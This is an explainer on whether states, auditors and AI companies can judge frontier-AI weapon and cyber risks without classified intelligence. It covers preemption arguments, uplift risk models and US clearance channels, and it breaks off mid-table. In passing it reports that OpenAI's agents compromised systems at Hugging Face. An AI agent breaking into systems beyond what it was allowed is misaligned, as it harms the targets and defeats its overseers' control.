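# Can Non-Federal Bodies Assess National-Security AI Risks Without Classified Intelligence?

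## Who says that classified intelligence is needed to judge AI risks, and why?

In the United States, the federal government and the states disagree over who should regulate the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. They disagree most sharply over a few national-security dangers: a model might help someone break into computer networks, make a biological or chemical weapon, or shut down a power grid. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring large developers to explain how they assess and limit these dangers. Opponents want Congress to override these laws, which lawyers call preemption, and leave the subject to the federal government.

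Some of those opponents argue, as part of their case, that judging these dangers soundly takes classified intelligence, which states do not have. Private auditors and non-profit testing groups also work without it, as do, for the most part, the companies that build the models. If the opponents are right, the safety assessments these organisations publish may lack the most important facts. But Congress could also rely on the argument even if it is wrong, and override useful state laws that no federal law yet replaces.

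### Classified, sensitive and open information

Classified information is information that the US government protects by law because disclosing it would damage national security. To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance, which is a government finding that the person may receive such information. The person's work must also require that particular document, a condition officials call "need to know". For example, a cleared engineer at a water company has no right to read intelligence about a foreign weapons laboratory.

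Federal officials decide who gets a clearance and who needs to know. So when a state legislator lacks classified intelligence, the cause is a federal decision. Federal officials can change that decision, at least in part, by clearing a state official or by rewriting a secret report so that people without clearances may read it.

Sensitive information is unclassified material with restricted circulation, such as reports marked "For Official Use Only". Companies and state agencies, including police departments, can hold it without clearances but may not publish it.

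A "non-federal body" is any organisation outside the US federal government, including a state or its agencies, a private auditor, a non-profit evaluator, a university, an infrastructure operator such as a power company, or an AI company. OpenAI and California are both non-federal bodies, so the secrecy argument is awkward for OpenAI to use.

### Where the argument comes from

Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) made an early version of this argument in June 2024, during the debate over California's SB 1047. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, they asked how state legislators "lacking access to classified intelligence and other national security information" could weigh safety rules against the harm to a geopolitically crucial industry. Under the bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that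 their models could not cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure, such as energy and water systems.

This is a claim about policy more than about testing. The intelligence that would help with such a trade-off might concern, for example, how close foreign rivals are to American developers, and a legislator could lack it but still know what a given model can do. The claim takes up one sentence of the article, in a paragraph on whether California could staff a competent regulator. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein named a different objection as the most fundamental, which is that Californians' tolerance for risk may differ from the country's. Ball was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and Rozenshtein is a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division. Neither wrote as an employee of an AI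 company. Both wanted preemption, as the article's title states.

OpenAI opposed the same bill two months later on related grounds. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that federal agencies, including defence and intelligence agencies, had the resources and knowledge to manage chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also argued that states competing for the few available experts would dilute that knowledge. The word "classified" does not appear in the letter.

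In a February 2026 opinion article for Fox News, *AI raises the stakes for national security*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, argues that preventing the worst harms takes technical expertise and "classified systems that only the federal government possesses" (Lehane, 2026). He says states acting alone often have to fall back on liability, which punishes a company after the harm. States would keep responsibility for consumer protection, civil rights and the use of AI in schools and workplaces.

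This argument has two problems. The California and New York laws, which Lehane praises in the same article, go beyond liability by requiring developers to publish their safety frameworks whether or not anyone has been hurt. The term "classified systems" is also vague. It could mean intelligence holdings or secure computers on which officials can run a test that contains secret material, and a state might need one but not the other.

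OpenAI's fullest statement of its position is *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026), a proposal for a federal law. It lists access to classified intelligence first among the federal government's "unique capabilities" "that no private company can replicate". OpenAI also supports non-federal work in the proposal. It calls the states "valuable laboratories", wants Congress to build on the California, New York and Illinois laws, and wants developers to hire independent auditors every year. It also wants certified outside organisations to carry out periodic technical assessments, because it says good evaluation needs "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". Under the proposal, Congress would preempt state laws on the same risks once the federal system exists.

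OpenAI has an obvious stake in the argument. State laws bind it, and it would gain from a single national rulebook, particularly one under which the federal evaluator could recommend changes to a model but not block its release. That is a reason to read the argument closely, though it does not make the argument wrong. A more serious weakness is how little the argument explains. Ball and Rozenshtein, Lehane and the OpenAI proposal each assert that classified access matters, but none describes a kind of secret fact that would change the verdict on a model. They could have said, without revealing the secrets, whether they had in mind the plans of terrorist groups, the weaknesses of the power grid, or something else.

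### Grounds for preemption that do not depend on secrecy

Most of the case against state AI laws does not depend on classified information. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, recommends that Congress bar states from regulating how companies develop AI. It argues that development is "inherently interstate" and matters for diplomacy and national security, and it objects to "fifty discordant" standards. It does not mention classified information. President Trump created the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force by executive order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they burden interstate commerce or conflict with federal law (The Next Web, 2026).

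Even the national-security argument for federal authority over AI can be made without classified evidence. Frazier (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, told a House subcommittee that threats to national security and economic stability put frontier models "squarely and exclusively" under national authority. For the main example, biological weapons, Frazier cited a public report by a national commission on biotechnology and a public paper by researchers at Georgia Tech and Yale. Frazier's deeper objection to state regulation is that a developer cannot afford a separate training run for each state, so one state's rule changes the model that everyone else gets. Giving state legislators security clearances would not solve this problem.

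The argument that judging AI risks requires classified intelligence is most easily confused with the argument that it requires federal expertise. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history written for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that Congress has usually preempted state technology laws to prevent a patchwork, to restrain an outlier state, or to draw on federal expertise. They think the federal case is strongest for the development of general-purpose models and for extreme risks such as weapons proliferation. But a state can hire experts if it has the money and can find them, whereas it cannot buy access to classified intelligence.

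Access to classified intelligence would not help answer one strong objection to Illinois's audit rule. Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors under the law, so auditors will compete to give them the least trouble, and the state has neither the explicit rulemaking power nor the capacity to stop this.

Secrecy also differs from the other grounds, such as a patchwork of laws or a burden on commerce, because it is not only a complaint about states. If a lack of classified intelligence prevents states from judging AI risks, it prevents private auditors and university laboratories from doing so just as much, even in a country with no state AI laws.

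### The case for state action

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill that had started the argument, but plainly disagreed with those who say the state has no role in regulating the national security implications of AI (Newsom, 2024). He faulted the bill for singling out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He said any state approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and noted that state agencies were already analysing how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure.

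Wiener's answer to OpenAI was more practical. Payment Expert (2024) reported the senator's view that Congress would ideally handle the matter. Congress had not done so, and Wiener could point to two supporters of the bill with long experience of defence secrets, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the former assistant secretary of defence Andrew Weber. Their support counts against the idea that anyone who had seen the classified intelligence would want states to stay out, though it does not prove the bill was sound.

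Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, replied directly to Ball, Rozenshtein and Frazier. Salib, a law professor and a sceptic of most AI regulation, argued that their complaints about vague terms and thin budgets would count against any law. This reply is weaker against the secrecy argument, which Salib does not discuss, because every regulator is short of staff but only some lack access to the relevant intelligence. Another of Salib's points does bear on secrecy. Under SB 1047 and New York's bill, companies would choose the safeguards, so state officials would never have to work out the right precaution from their own knowledge of the threat. The laws passed since follow a similar pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that modest proposals that mirrored what companies already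 did became law, while the most demanding ones failed.

This moves the difficulty to the company, which is also a non-federal body and must be able to assess the risks if state officials are to rely on its assessment. The sponsors of the three state laws seem comfortable with that. In 2026, after reports that OpenAI's agents had compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face, the sponsors called for a pact among developers to pace their work, with independent verification, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

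People between the two camps want Washington to lead and the states to keep some room to regulate. Bullock, perhaps the clearest case, concedes that the federal government has "orders of magnitude" more regulatory capacity than any state, but judges that the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill of 2026, would do net harm because it would block a broad and poorly defined class of state laws for three years. The proposed remedy is for Congress to preempt a category of state law only where it has put a federal rule in its place. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on outside auditing and so has its own interest in the matter, welcomed a later federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, but asked in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

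### Four premises

For the secrecy argument to justify leaving these judgements to Washington, four things have to be true:

1. The facts that decide how dangerous a model is are secret.
2. Only federal bodies can obtain those facts.
3. Federal bodies use them well when they judge AI models.
4. Without those facts, a judgement is too poor to act on.

The claim that the decisive facts are secret is plausible for some questions and doubtful for others. Anyone with access to a model can find out whether it can complete a simulated break-in, but an intelligence agency may have secret information about whether a particular group is looking for that kind of help.

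The law gives federal officials control over access to classified intelligence, as the clearance rules show, but they can still share it. Federal control also doesn't mean that every federal body has what it needs. In its proposal, OpenAI asks that Congress secure classified computing for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced AI models, and that other agencies "immediately make available" their data on cyber and weapons threats. These requests suggest that CAISI does not already have all it needs.

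The argument's supporters offer the least defense for its premise that the government can make good use of classified intelligence. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line commentary written for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's proposal, accepts that classified intelligence is a real federal asset. But the clearances and data-sharing arrangements for applying it to AI models "do not currently exist in usable form", and in Khan's view building them may be harder than gathering the intelligence was. An evaluator also needs access to the model, up-to-date methods and people who know how to use them, and developers are ahead of the government on these. The federal government has since begun to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409, of June 2026. Later that month the Commerce Department used export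 controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a model over its cyber capabilities. Bullock leaves open whether the decision was wise, but describes a government that was apparently caught by surprise and improvised, even though it had the intelligence services on its side.

The fourth premise matters most, and OpenAI's own proposal is hard to reconcile with it. Under that proposal, developers would evaluate their models for severe risks and keep the final decision on release. If CAISI ran out of time or staff, they could release the model without a federal evaluation and without penalty. OpenAI evidently thinks that a company without classified intelligence can judge a model well enough to release it. It is hard to see why an outside auditor with the same access to the model could not check that judgement. A supporter of the premise could answer that a regulator binds other people and so ought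 to know more than a company deciding about its own product. But a bad release can harm the public, as a bad rule can, and missing intelligence can make a dangerous model look safe or a harmless one look dangerous.

History provides evidence on all four premises. Long before frontier AI, federal agencies were passing secret threat information to state governments and to the private companies that run power grids, banks and hospitals. That experience helps show which facts were really secret, who managed to obtain them, how well federal agencies handled them, and what operators could do when they didn't receive them.

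## Which parts of an AI risk estimate depend on secret information?

One way to find out whether a secret fact could change the verdict on a model is to write an AI risk estimate as a calculation and ask who knows each number in it. A simple version is:

added successful attacks per year = *N* × *a* × (*p1* − *p0*)

*N* is the number of groups that want to carry out a certain kind of attack, and *a* is the chance that each group tries in a given year. An attempt succeeds with probability *p0* without an AI model and *p1* with one. Multiplying *N*, *a* and the relevant success probability by the average harm of a successful attack gives the expected harm per year.

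The model's uplift is how much it raises the attacker's chance of success. Researchers state uplift either as a difference (*p1* − *p0*) or as a ratio (*p1* ÷ *p0*). For example, a rise from 1% to 3% is a difference of two percentage points and a ratio of three.

Researchers outside government already make estimates of roughly this form. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses six factors to estimate the risk that one person, or a group of up to five, deliberately starts an epidemic. Both papers also let AI change the number of people who try, since a capable assistant may tempt people who would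 otherwise have done nothing. The simple formula keeps *N* and *a* fixed, so it underestimates the risk if that happens.

### Who knows each number

| Part of the estimate | What governments may know in secret | What is public | What only companies or operators know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with intent (*N*) | Names, members and aims of groups under surveillance | Court cases, terrorism databases | Suspicious users of an AI company's models |
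| Yearly chance of trying (*a*) | Plans, abandoned attempts | Reported attacks | Attacks that victims noticed but never reported |
| Success without AI (*p0*) | Classified weapons research, foiled attacks | Case studies, experiments with people who have no AI help | Defences and past breaches at a particular site |
| Success with AI (*p1*) | Results of classified tests | Tests of released models | What unreleased models can do |
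| Harm per success | Classified studies of how damage spreads | Past epidemics, blackouts and financial losses | Backup equipment and recovery plans |

Righetti graded the public evidence for each part of the epidemic estimate. It is good on how many people have the necessary education and money and, because of the large literature on natural pandemics, on how many people an epidemic might kill. It is poor on how many people could do the laboratory work, how many would want to, and how likely a released virus is to spread. The number who would want to is the only part for which Righetti suggests that national security agencies may have private data. Righetti says that uplift trials, which compare people working with and without an AI model, may help estimate how many could do the laboratory work. Universities and private groups already run these trials.

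In cybersecurity, much of the missing information is private but not classified. Murray and colleagues found little public data on how many attackers there are or how often they attack, because criminals don't publish this information. Victims often hide breaches to protect their reputations, and some breaches go unnoticed. As an example of better data, Murray and colleagues cite work that used incident records from Google's security teams. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says AI companies hold much of the critical information about what their newest models can do. A federal agency would therefore have to ask companies for some of the same facts that a state would.

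### How a briefing about attackers changes the estimate

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outside evaluator tests a model and concludes that it raises a group's chance of success in an attack from 1% to 3%. If each group has a 5% chance of trying in any year, the model adds an expected 0.05 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.001 successful attacks per group per year. The evaluator does not know how many such groups exist.

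| Number of groups (*N*) | Added successful attacks per year | Roughly one extra success every |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 500 years |
| 20 | 0.02 | 50 years |
| 200 | 0.2 | 5 years |

An intelligence agency's knowledge of *N* is therefore important, because the risk varies a hundredfold with *N*. But the threefold uplift is the same in every row, and as long as the groups are all alike, the ranking of models is too. If this model gives twice the uplift of another, it adds twice as many attacks at any value of *N*.

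Whether the agency's knowledge would change a decision depends on the decision rule. Suppose a regulator acts when a model adds more than 0.05 successful attacks a year, which with these numbers means more than 50 groups. If public sources show that there are between 2 and 20 groups, the regulator would not act, with or without a briefing. If they leave a range of 10 to 200, a briefing could change the decision.

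Intelligence about how often groups try can change the result in the same way. With 20 groups, the model falls below the line, but it would cross the line if each group were three times as likely to try as the evaluator assumed.

Real risk estimates can fall close to a threshold. Righetti considered an AI system that would enable another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a known virus, and would also help them plan an attack. Righetti estimated that this would raise the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0% a year. That is about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion, the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework.

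Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records then gave their own estimates. Their medians imply about 6,000 more deaths, or about $50 billion at the same rate. Halving the assumed number of people with intent would put Righetti's estimate below OpenAI's threshold, and doubling it would raise the reviewers' estimate to the threshold. Secret information about intent could therefore change whether either estimate reaches the threshold. But Righetti's 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, and uncertainty about intent is only one reason the range is so wide.

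### Secrets about technique, targets and consequences

Now suppose that the evaluator graded the model's advice against published science, and that a federal laboratory has a classified answer key showing that the advice agrees with the published papers but would fail in practice. Then *p1* falls from 0.03 to 0.01, the same as *p0*, and the model adds no successful attacks whether there are 2 groups or 200. The evaluator's estimate of a threefold uplift was wrong, and information about attackers would not have revealed the error. An answer key could also show that the evaluator underestimated the uplift, because advice the graders had marked wrong would work.

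CSET reports that CAISI and the national laboratories have worked on evaluations that use classified datasets to judge models' chemical and biological risks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has evaluated Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

An evaluator has less need for an answer key when an experiment can show whether an AI's advice works. To find out whether AI helps with laboratory work, Righetti would run an uplift trial, in which the laboratory result shows who succeeded. Nobody can safely carry out an attack to test the plan, or release a new virus to see whether it spreads, so for these questions Righetti would rely on panels of judges appointed by the US national security community. The case for secret knowledge is therefore stronger for attack planning and new viruses than for laboratory skills.

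Secrets about targets can also make a test misleading. A model might break into a simulated power plant that lacks the real plant's manual shut-off, in which case *p1* is lower than the test suggests. Or the real plant may have old equipment that almost anyone could break into, so *p0* is already high and AI adds little. The operator may know these details when neither the AI evaluator nor the intelligence services do. Murray and colleagues chose not to model particular networks, partly because data at that level are sparse. They modelled broad types of target, such as small businesses or large infrastructure sites, so their estimates give little information about any one plant.

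Secrets about consequences, like secrets about attackers, change the size of the estimate. If a classified study showed that a blackout would cost ten times what economists had thought, the expected harm from blackouts would rise tenfold for every model, but the models' uplift would not change. Public estimates of harm can also be very uncertain. Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic that takes hold is 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

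In general, secret information about attackers and consequences scales a risk estimate up or down, while secrets about technique can show that the test result was wrong. Secrets about targets can also do this if the evaluator tested the model on an unrealistic target.

### Why the same model helps some attackers more than others

The example with identical groups leaves out important differences in what attackers already know and own. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI models, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. Money, for instance, ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. A threat-actor profile consists of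 one level for each attribute.

Zhang argues that prior knowledge determines how much of the gap AI has to fill. An expert may need only a little help with a complex task, whereas a novice may depend on AI for work that the expert finds routine. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the research, apply similar reasoning to biological attacks:

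- Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting. They still lack expertise and have trouble with the physical work.
- Organised groups can do more with the same information, because they can pool skills and equipment.
- States start from a high level, so their relative gain may be smaller. But a modest improvement may matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialist staff and advanced laboratories.

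Suppose AI raises a lone actor's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, and a state's from 40% to 50%. The lone actor's chance has risen tenfold and the state's by only a quarter, but the formula uses the increase in percentage points, which is 0.9 for the lone actor and 10 for the state.

Righetti's estimate shows the same difference between individuals. Righetti assumes that about 20% of people with doctorates in laboratory biology could make a known virus without AI, and 40% could with it. For people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, the assumed figures are 1% and 11%. The biologists gain more percentage points, but the bachelor's group is over a hundred times as large. Righetti also assumes that, without AI, a biologist is ten times as likely to try as someone in the bachelor's group.

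Secret intelligence might help with that last assumption, which affects more than the scale of the result. If intelligence showed that only the trained biologists ever try, the sevenfold rise in Righetti's estimate would become a twofold rise.

Information about attackers can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, Model A might add two percentage points to a novice group's chance of success and one point to an expert group's, while Model B adds nothing for novices and five points for experts. Each group again has a 5% chance of trying in a year. With 20 novice groups and 2 expert groups, Model A adds 0.021 successful attacks a year and Model B adds 0.005. With 2 novice groups and 20 expert groups, Model A adds 0.012 and Model B adds 0.05.

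An evaluator without classified intelligence can still report uplift separately for each kind of user, as Chan and colleagues recommend. Anyone who knows more about the attackers can then combine these results with their own numbers.

There is less evidence that uplift rises or falls steadily from novices to states. Across nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found no clear link between an attacker's skill and the increase in risk. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, while the estimated risk from espionage by the most capable states fell. But these comparisons are weak evidence, because the uplift estimates came from a language model simulating cybersecurity experts. The researchers think its overly narrow ranges partly explain the fall in espionage risk. The results also concern AI models from October 2025, which are now well behind the best.

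AI companies often give only loose descriptions of the attackers they worry about. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve developers in April 2026. Magic, a coding company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other developers wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker.

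There is more agreement on biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows that Anthropic and OpenAI both have one threshold for people with some technical training who want a known weapon, and a higher one for experts.

Companies do not need classified intelligence to write more precise profiles. Zhang built the levels from published research, including a study of how 254 terrorist groups organised themselves. A government could add the number of real groups that fit each profile.

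### Using expert judgement where data are missing

For some parts of an estimate nobody has good data, so researchers ask experts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the experts' judgements with other evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of boxes and arrows. Each box stands for something uncertain, such as the quality of an AI-written phishing email, and holds the probability of each possible value. An arrow from one box to another means that the value of the first affects the probabilities in the second. When new evidence changes one box, a computer recalculates the connected boxes.

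Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks that a step in an attack succeeds 20% of the time, and researchers count this opinion as 10 observed attempts, 2 of them successful. If they then obtain records of 30 real attempts, 15 of them successful, the combined estimate is 17 in 40, or about 43%. If they had counted the opinion as 100 attempts, the estimate would be 35 in 130, or about 27%. Researchers have to choose this weight themselves, and it matters a great deal when data are scarce.

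Officials can add classified evidence to the network in the same way. An official with secret records of those 30 attempts can update one box and leave the rest as outside researchers built it.

Murray and colleagues used a network of this kind to model ransomware attacks on small businesses. They divided the attack into steps from a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, then multiplied together the chances of success at each step, given success at the one before. Small gains at each step therefore compound. With three steps, raising each chance from 50% to 60% increases the chance of overall success from 12.5% to about 22%.

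Of 43 cybersecurity experts invited to estimate these chances, nine agreed to take part. They judged how each number would change if an AI model could solve certain hacking tasks from public tests. They gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated everything again.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage done, than about the chances of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% while a count of attackers has no upper limit. Of these factors, governments are most likely to have useful secrets about the number of attackers. But across all nine scenarios, each factor contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so even a perfect count of attackers would have left much of it in place.

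Experts can also judge the final risk directly. In a memo on AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities. That is a fivefold rise, compared with sevenfold in Righetti's estimate and sixfold in the reviewers'. The three starting points, 0.3%, 0.15% and 0.1%, differ by up to a factor of three. The similar estimates of relative uplift are encouraging, but they are not independent, because Righetti used survey data from the same institute.

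Bayesian networks cannot make up for poor evidence. Jackson and colleagues warn that experts often disagree about threats that have not yet materialised, and that security companies may exaggerate a danger in their reports to increase demand. There is also no long record of AI-enabled disasters to check the networks against. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. They published the figures so that other experts could identify points of disagreement and improve the estimates.

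## How do states and companies obtain secret threat information?

An outside evaluator trying to learn how many groups are planning a certain kind of attack, or whether a model's answers match a classified answer key, has to ask a federal agency for a clearance or for an unclassified rewrite of the information. Agencies share unclassified material, whether rewritten or never secret, far more often than classified material. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) describes "the vast majority" of the information it shares with companies as unclassified.

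### The three conditions for access

Executive Order 13526, which the White House issued in December 2009, sets three conditions for reading classified information:

1. The head of a federal agency, or an official acting for the head, has granted the person a clearance, usually after a background investigation.
2. The person has signed an approved non-disclosure agreement.
3. The person needs to know the information.

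The need-to-know condition will probably give AI evaluators the most trouble. Agencies may waive it for historians and some former senior officials, but the order contains no similar waiver for scientists or auditors.

People with access to classified documents may not remove them from official premises without authorisation, and officials who leave an agency may not take any with them. So a non-profit evaluator that hires a former intelligence analyst gains someone who knows what to look for but who cannot bring any classified documents.

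The order also requires agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet the three conditions. An agency may pass another agency's report to a "U.S. entity", a term that includes state governments, unless the agency that wrote the report has marked it as needing prior consent.

### State officials

The White House's *Executive Order 13549* (2010) applies these rules to state, local, tribal and private-sector recipients. A federal agency must sponsor each person and check periodically that they still need access. DHS runs the programme and processes applications when a sponsor asks it to. Clearances normally stop at Secret, the level between Confidential and Top Secret, though a sponsor can allow a higher level for someone with a "demonstrated and foreseeable need". Agencies must accept clearances granted by other agencies.

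Governors may receive classified information without a background investigation if they sign the non-disclosure agreement, unless the official granting access finds disqualifying conduct. They cannot pass this exemption on to their staff.

The order covers elected and appointed officials, police officers, firefighters, public health professionals and emergency managers. A federal agency could therefore sponsor state legislators, who Ball and Rozenshtein argue lack classified intelligence. California's AI law requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose staff are covered as emergency managers. New York's position is less clear. Bullock notes that its AI law gives some rulemaking power to the Department of Financial Services, where an ordinary analyst would probably have to count as an "appointed official" to be covered. In every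 case, the federal agency can decline to sponsor.

A state office may store Secret documents only after its head has signed a security agreement and federal inspectors have accredited the site. Anything classified above Secret must stay at a site that a federal agency manages full time.

The federal government also keeps control of the information after sharing it, and state public-records laws do not apply to it. This protects the secret but limits how a regulator can use it. If a Secret briefing convinced California officials that a model was dangerous, they could not publish their reason and would have difficulty defending a fine in open court. The Federation of American Scientists, in *New Order on State, Local Access to Classified Info*, called this kind of access "a mixed blessing" that some qualified people may forgo because it stops them from sharing what they learn with anyone who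 is not cleared. This restriction is a bigger problem for an evaluator whose work consists of publishing findings.

The programme is still running. The Information Security Oversight Office's *State, Local, Tribal, and Private Sector Policy Advisory Committee (SLTPS-PAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) cover the committee's 30th public meeting, held in July 2026.

### Infrastructure operators and the experts who help them

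Executive Order 13549 defines the private sector broadly. The definition covers companies that own or run critical infrastructure, experts who assist them, people who lead their coordinating bodies, and anyone else who does not qualify for a contractor's clearance but whom the Secretary of Homeland Security judges to need one. Under the U.S. Code's *Clearances* section, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) must open the application process to infrastructure operators, their information-sharing bodies and "any other person" the secretary considers appropriate, but it does not have to approve their applications. DHS could therefore sponsor an AI auditor or a non-profit evaluator without a new law.

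The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, explained how an application works in a November 2022 notice, CISA's *Private Sector Clearance Program (PSCP)* (2022):

1. A federal official nominates the person on a request form, and a senior official in the same department approves it.
2. Officials confirm that the person has a role in CISA's mission and meets the criteria in the executive orders.
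3. CISA's security staff collect personal details, such as the person's date of birth and social security number, and enter them in the federal system for background investigations.
4. The person completes a security questionnaire online, and the investigation can begin.

CISA chooses people because they belong to a sector's coordinating council or association, or because they need the information for their job protecting infrastructure. It does not pay them.

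In the same notice, CISA lowered its estimate of yearly requests from 660 to 550. Even if every request came from a company, that would average about 34 a year for each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. The estimate counts requests, not the number of people who hold clearances.

The request form takes about ten minutes to fill out, but a background investigation often takes months. An evaluator who receives a new model a few weeks before its release therefore needs to have applied well before receiving it.

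Even officials who work with these rules have misunderstood them, according to *Surface Transportation Threats* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO interviewed DHS staff and people from the surface transport sector, which includes railways, pipelines and public transport. Some were wrong about whether the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), CISA or the department's intelligence office starts an application. Some were also wrong about whether each office limited how many people it would sponsor, and about which kinds of employee could apply.

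All three offices agreed to explain the process better. TSA finished written procedures and a fact sheet in July 2025. CISA emailed a fact sheet to staff in 2024, but GAO pointed out that anyone who joined later might never see it. The intelligence office's procedures were still under review in June 2025. Unlike a railway, which has a federal agency responsible for its sector, a non-profit AI evaluator does not obviously belong to any sector.

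Jenny Menna, a former DHS executive who moved to U.S. Bank, has also found gaps and inconsistencies among the clearance programmes for infrastructure companies. Menna concludes that the government should strengthen these programmes because sharing classified information is essential to countering threats from foreign states.

### Companies that need to hold secrets themselves

A cleared employee can attend a secret briefing, but the company needs a facility clearance to keep the documents or process them on its computers. Companies traditionally get this clearance through a classified federal contract.

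GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) describes how contractors gain access to secret information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency decides whether a company is eligible and grants the clearance. The company then sets up a security programme, which must include measures against employees who might leak or steal secrets. Government inspectors review the site and can recommend changes, and the agency can revoke the clearance if it finds certain weaknesses.

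The agency oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities. Some hold no classified material on site, which suggests that an AI evaluator could obtain a facility clearance without building secure rooms. But inspection capacity is limited. The agency generally aims to review each facility every 12 or 18 months, yet it carried out just over 4,600 reviews in fiscal year 2025, a rate that would leave an average of about 2.7 years between reviews of each facility. It recorded 815 security violations that year, including cases in which classified information ended up on unclassified computers.

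An AI company with a classified defence contract can use this route, but its need to know comes from the contract. Clearance to install a chatbot on a military network does not give a company access to intelligence about terrorist groups.

The White House's *Executive Order 13691* (2015) gave infrastructure companies without federal contracts another way to obtain secret threat information. It encourages companies and other organisations to form Information Sharing and Analysis Organizations, which exchange warnings about cyber threats. These can be for-profit or non-profit, include both public and private members, and focus on a sector, a region or a particular emerging threat. If one signs a voluntary agreement with DHS, the department can clear the organisation, its members and their facilities for access to classified information.

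*DHS CCIPP* (2020), section 117.22 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, carries this out. Normally a cleared company appoints its own facility security officer to ensure that staff follow the rules. Under this section, DHS takes on similar duties unless it provides otherwise, and the company must cooperate with DHS inspectors. This relieves the company of some of the work that makes a facility clearance expensive.

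AI developers and evaluators could try to use this route by forming an organisation focused on AI-enabled cyberattacks. However, the regulation authorises DHS to share classified information to further "cybersecurity information sharing among critical infrastructure partners", so the route would be a poor fit for an evaluator who wanted a classified answer key on biological weapons. The broad definition in Executive Order 13549, or a contract with a federal laboratory, looks more promising for that purpose.

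### Access without a full clearance

Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head disclose classified information to people who have no clearance in an emergency, when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the country. The agency must reveal as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information stays classified. This would suit a warning that someone is about to attack a dam, but not a routine test of an AI model.

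Agencies also use one-day read-ins, which give a person temporary access for a single briefing. The person signs a non-disclosure agreement and leaves without the documents. In 2013, for instance, the FBI gave bank security staff one-day clearances so it could brief them on a wave of attacks on bank websites. A read-in is much faster than a full clearance, but the person cannot check details later or show colleagues the evidence.

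A tearline avoids the need for a clearance. The analyst writes the full report for cleared readers, then adds a version at a lower classification that leaves out sources and methods. For example, a secret report might describe how an agency intercepted a criminal group's messages about a particular brand of control equipment. The part below the tearline might warn only that criminals are interested in that brand and advise operators to install the latest update.

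Tearlines would work well for some of the missing numbers in an AI risk estimate. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, a regulator would act if more than 50 groups wanted to carry out an attack. An agency could tell the regulator whether the number was above 50 without naming any group or revealing how it knew. The regulator would have to trust the agency's count because the evidence would remain secret.

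### Where the information travels

A clearance gives someone permission to read secrets, but an agency still needs a way to deliver them. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) covers 14 federal agencies that together use 11 methods to share cyber threat information with critical infrastructure operators. All 14 give briefings and issue written threat reports, nine work through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), and three use federal collaboration centres. CISA and the FBI serve all 16 sectors, while the other 12 agencies share sector-specific information.

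| Channel | Who takes part | What they receive | Is a clearance necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
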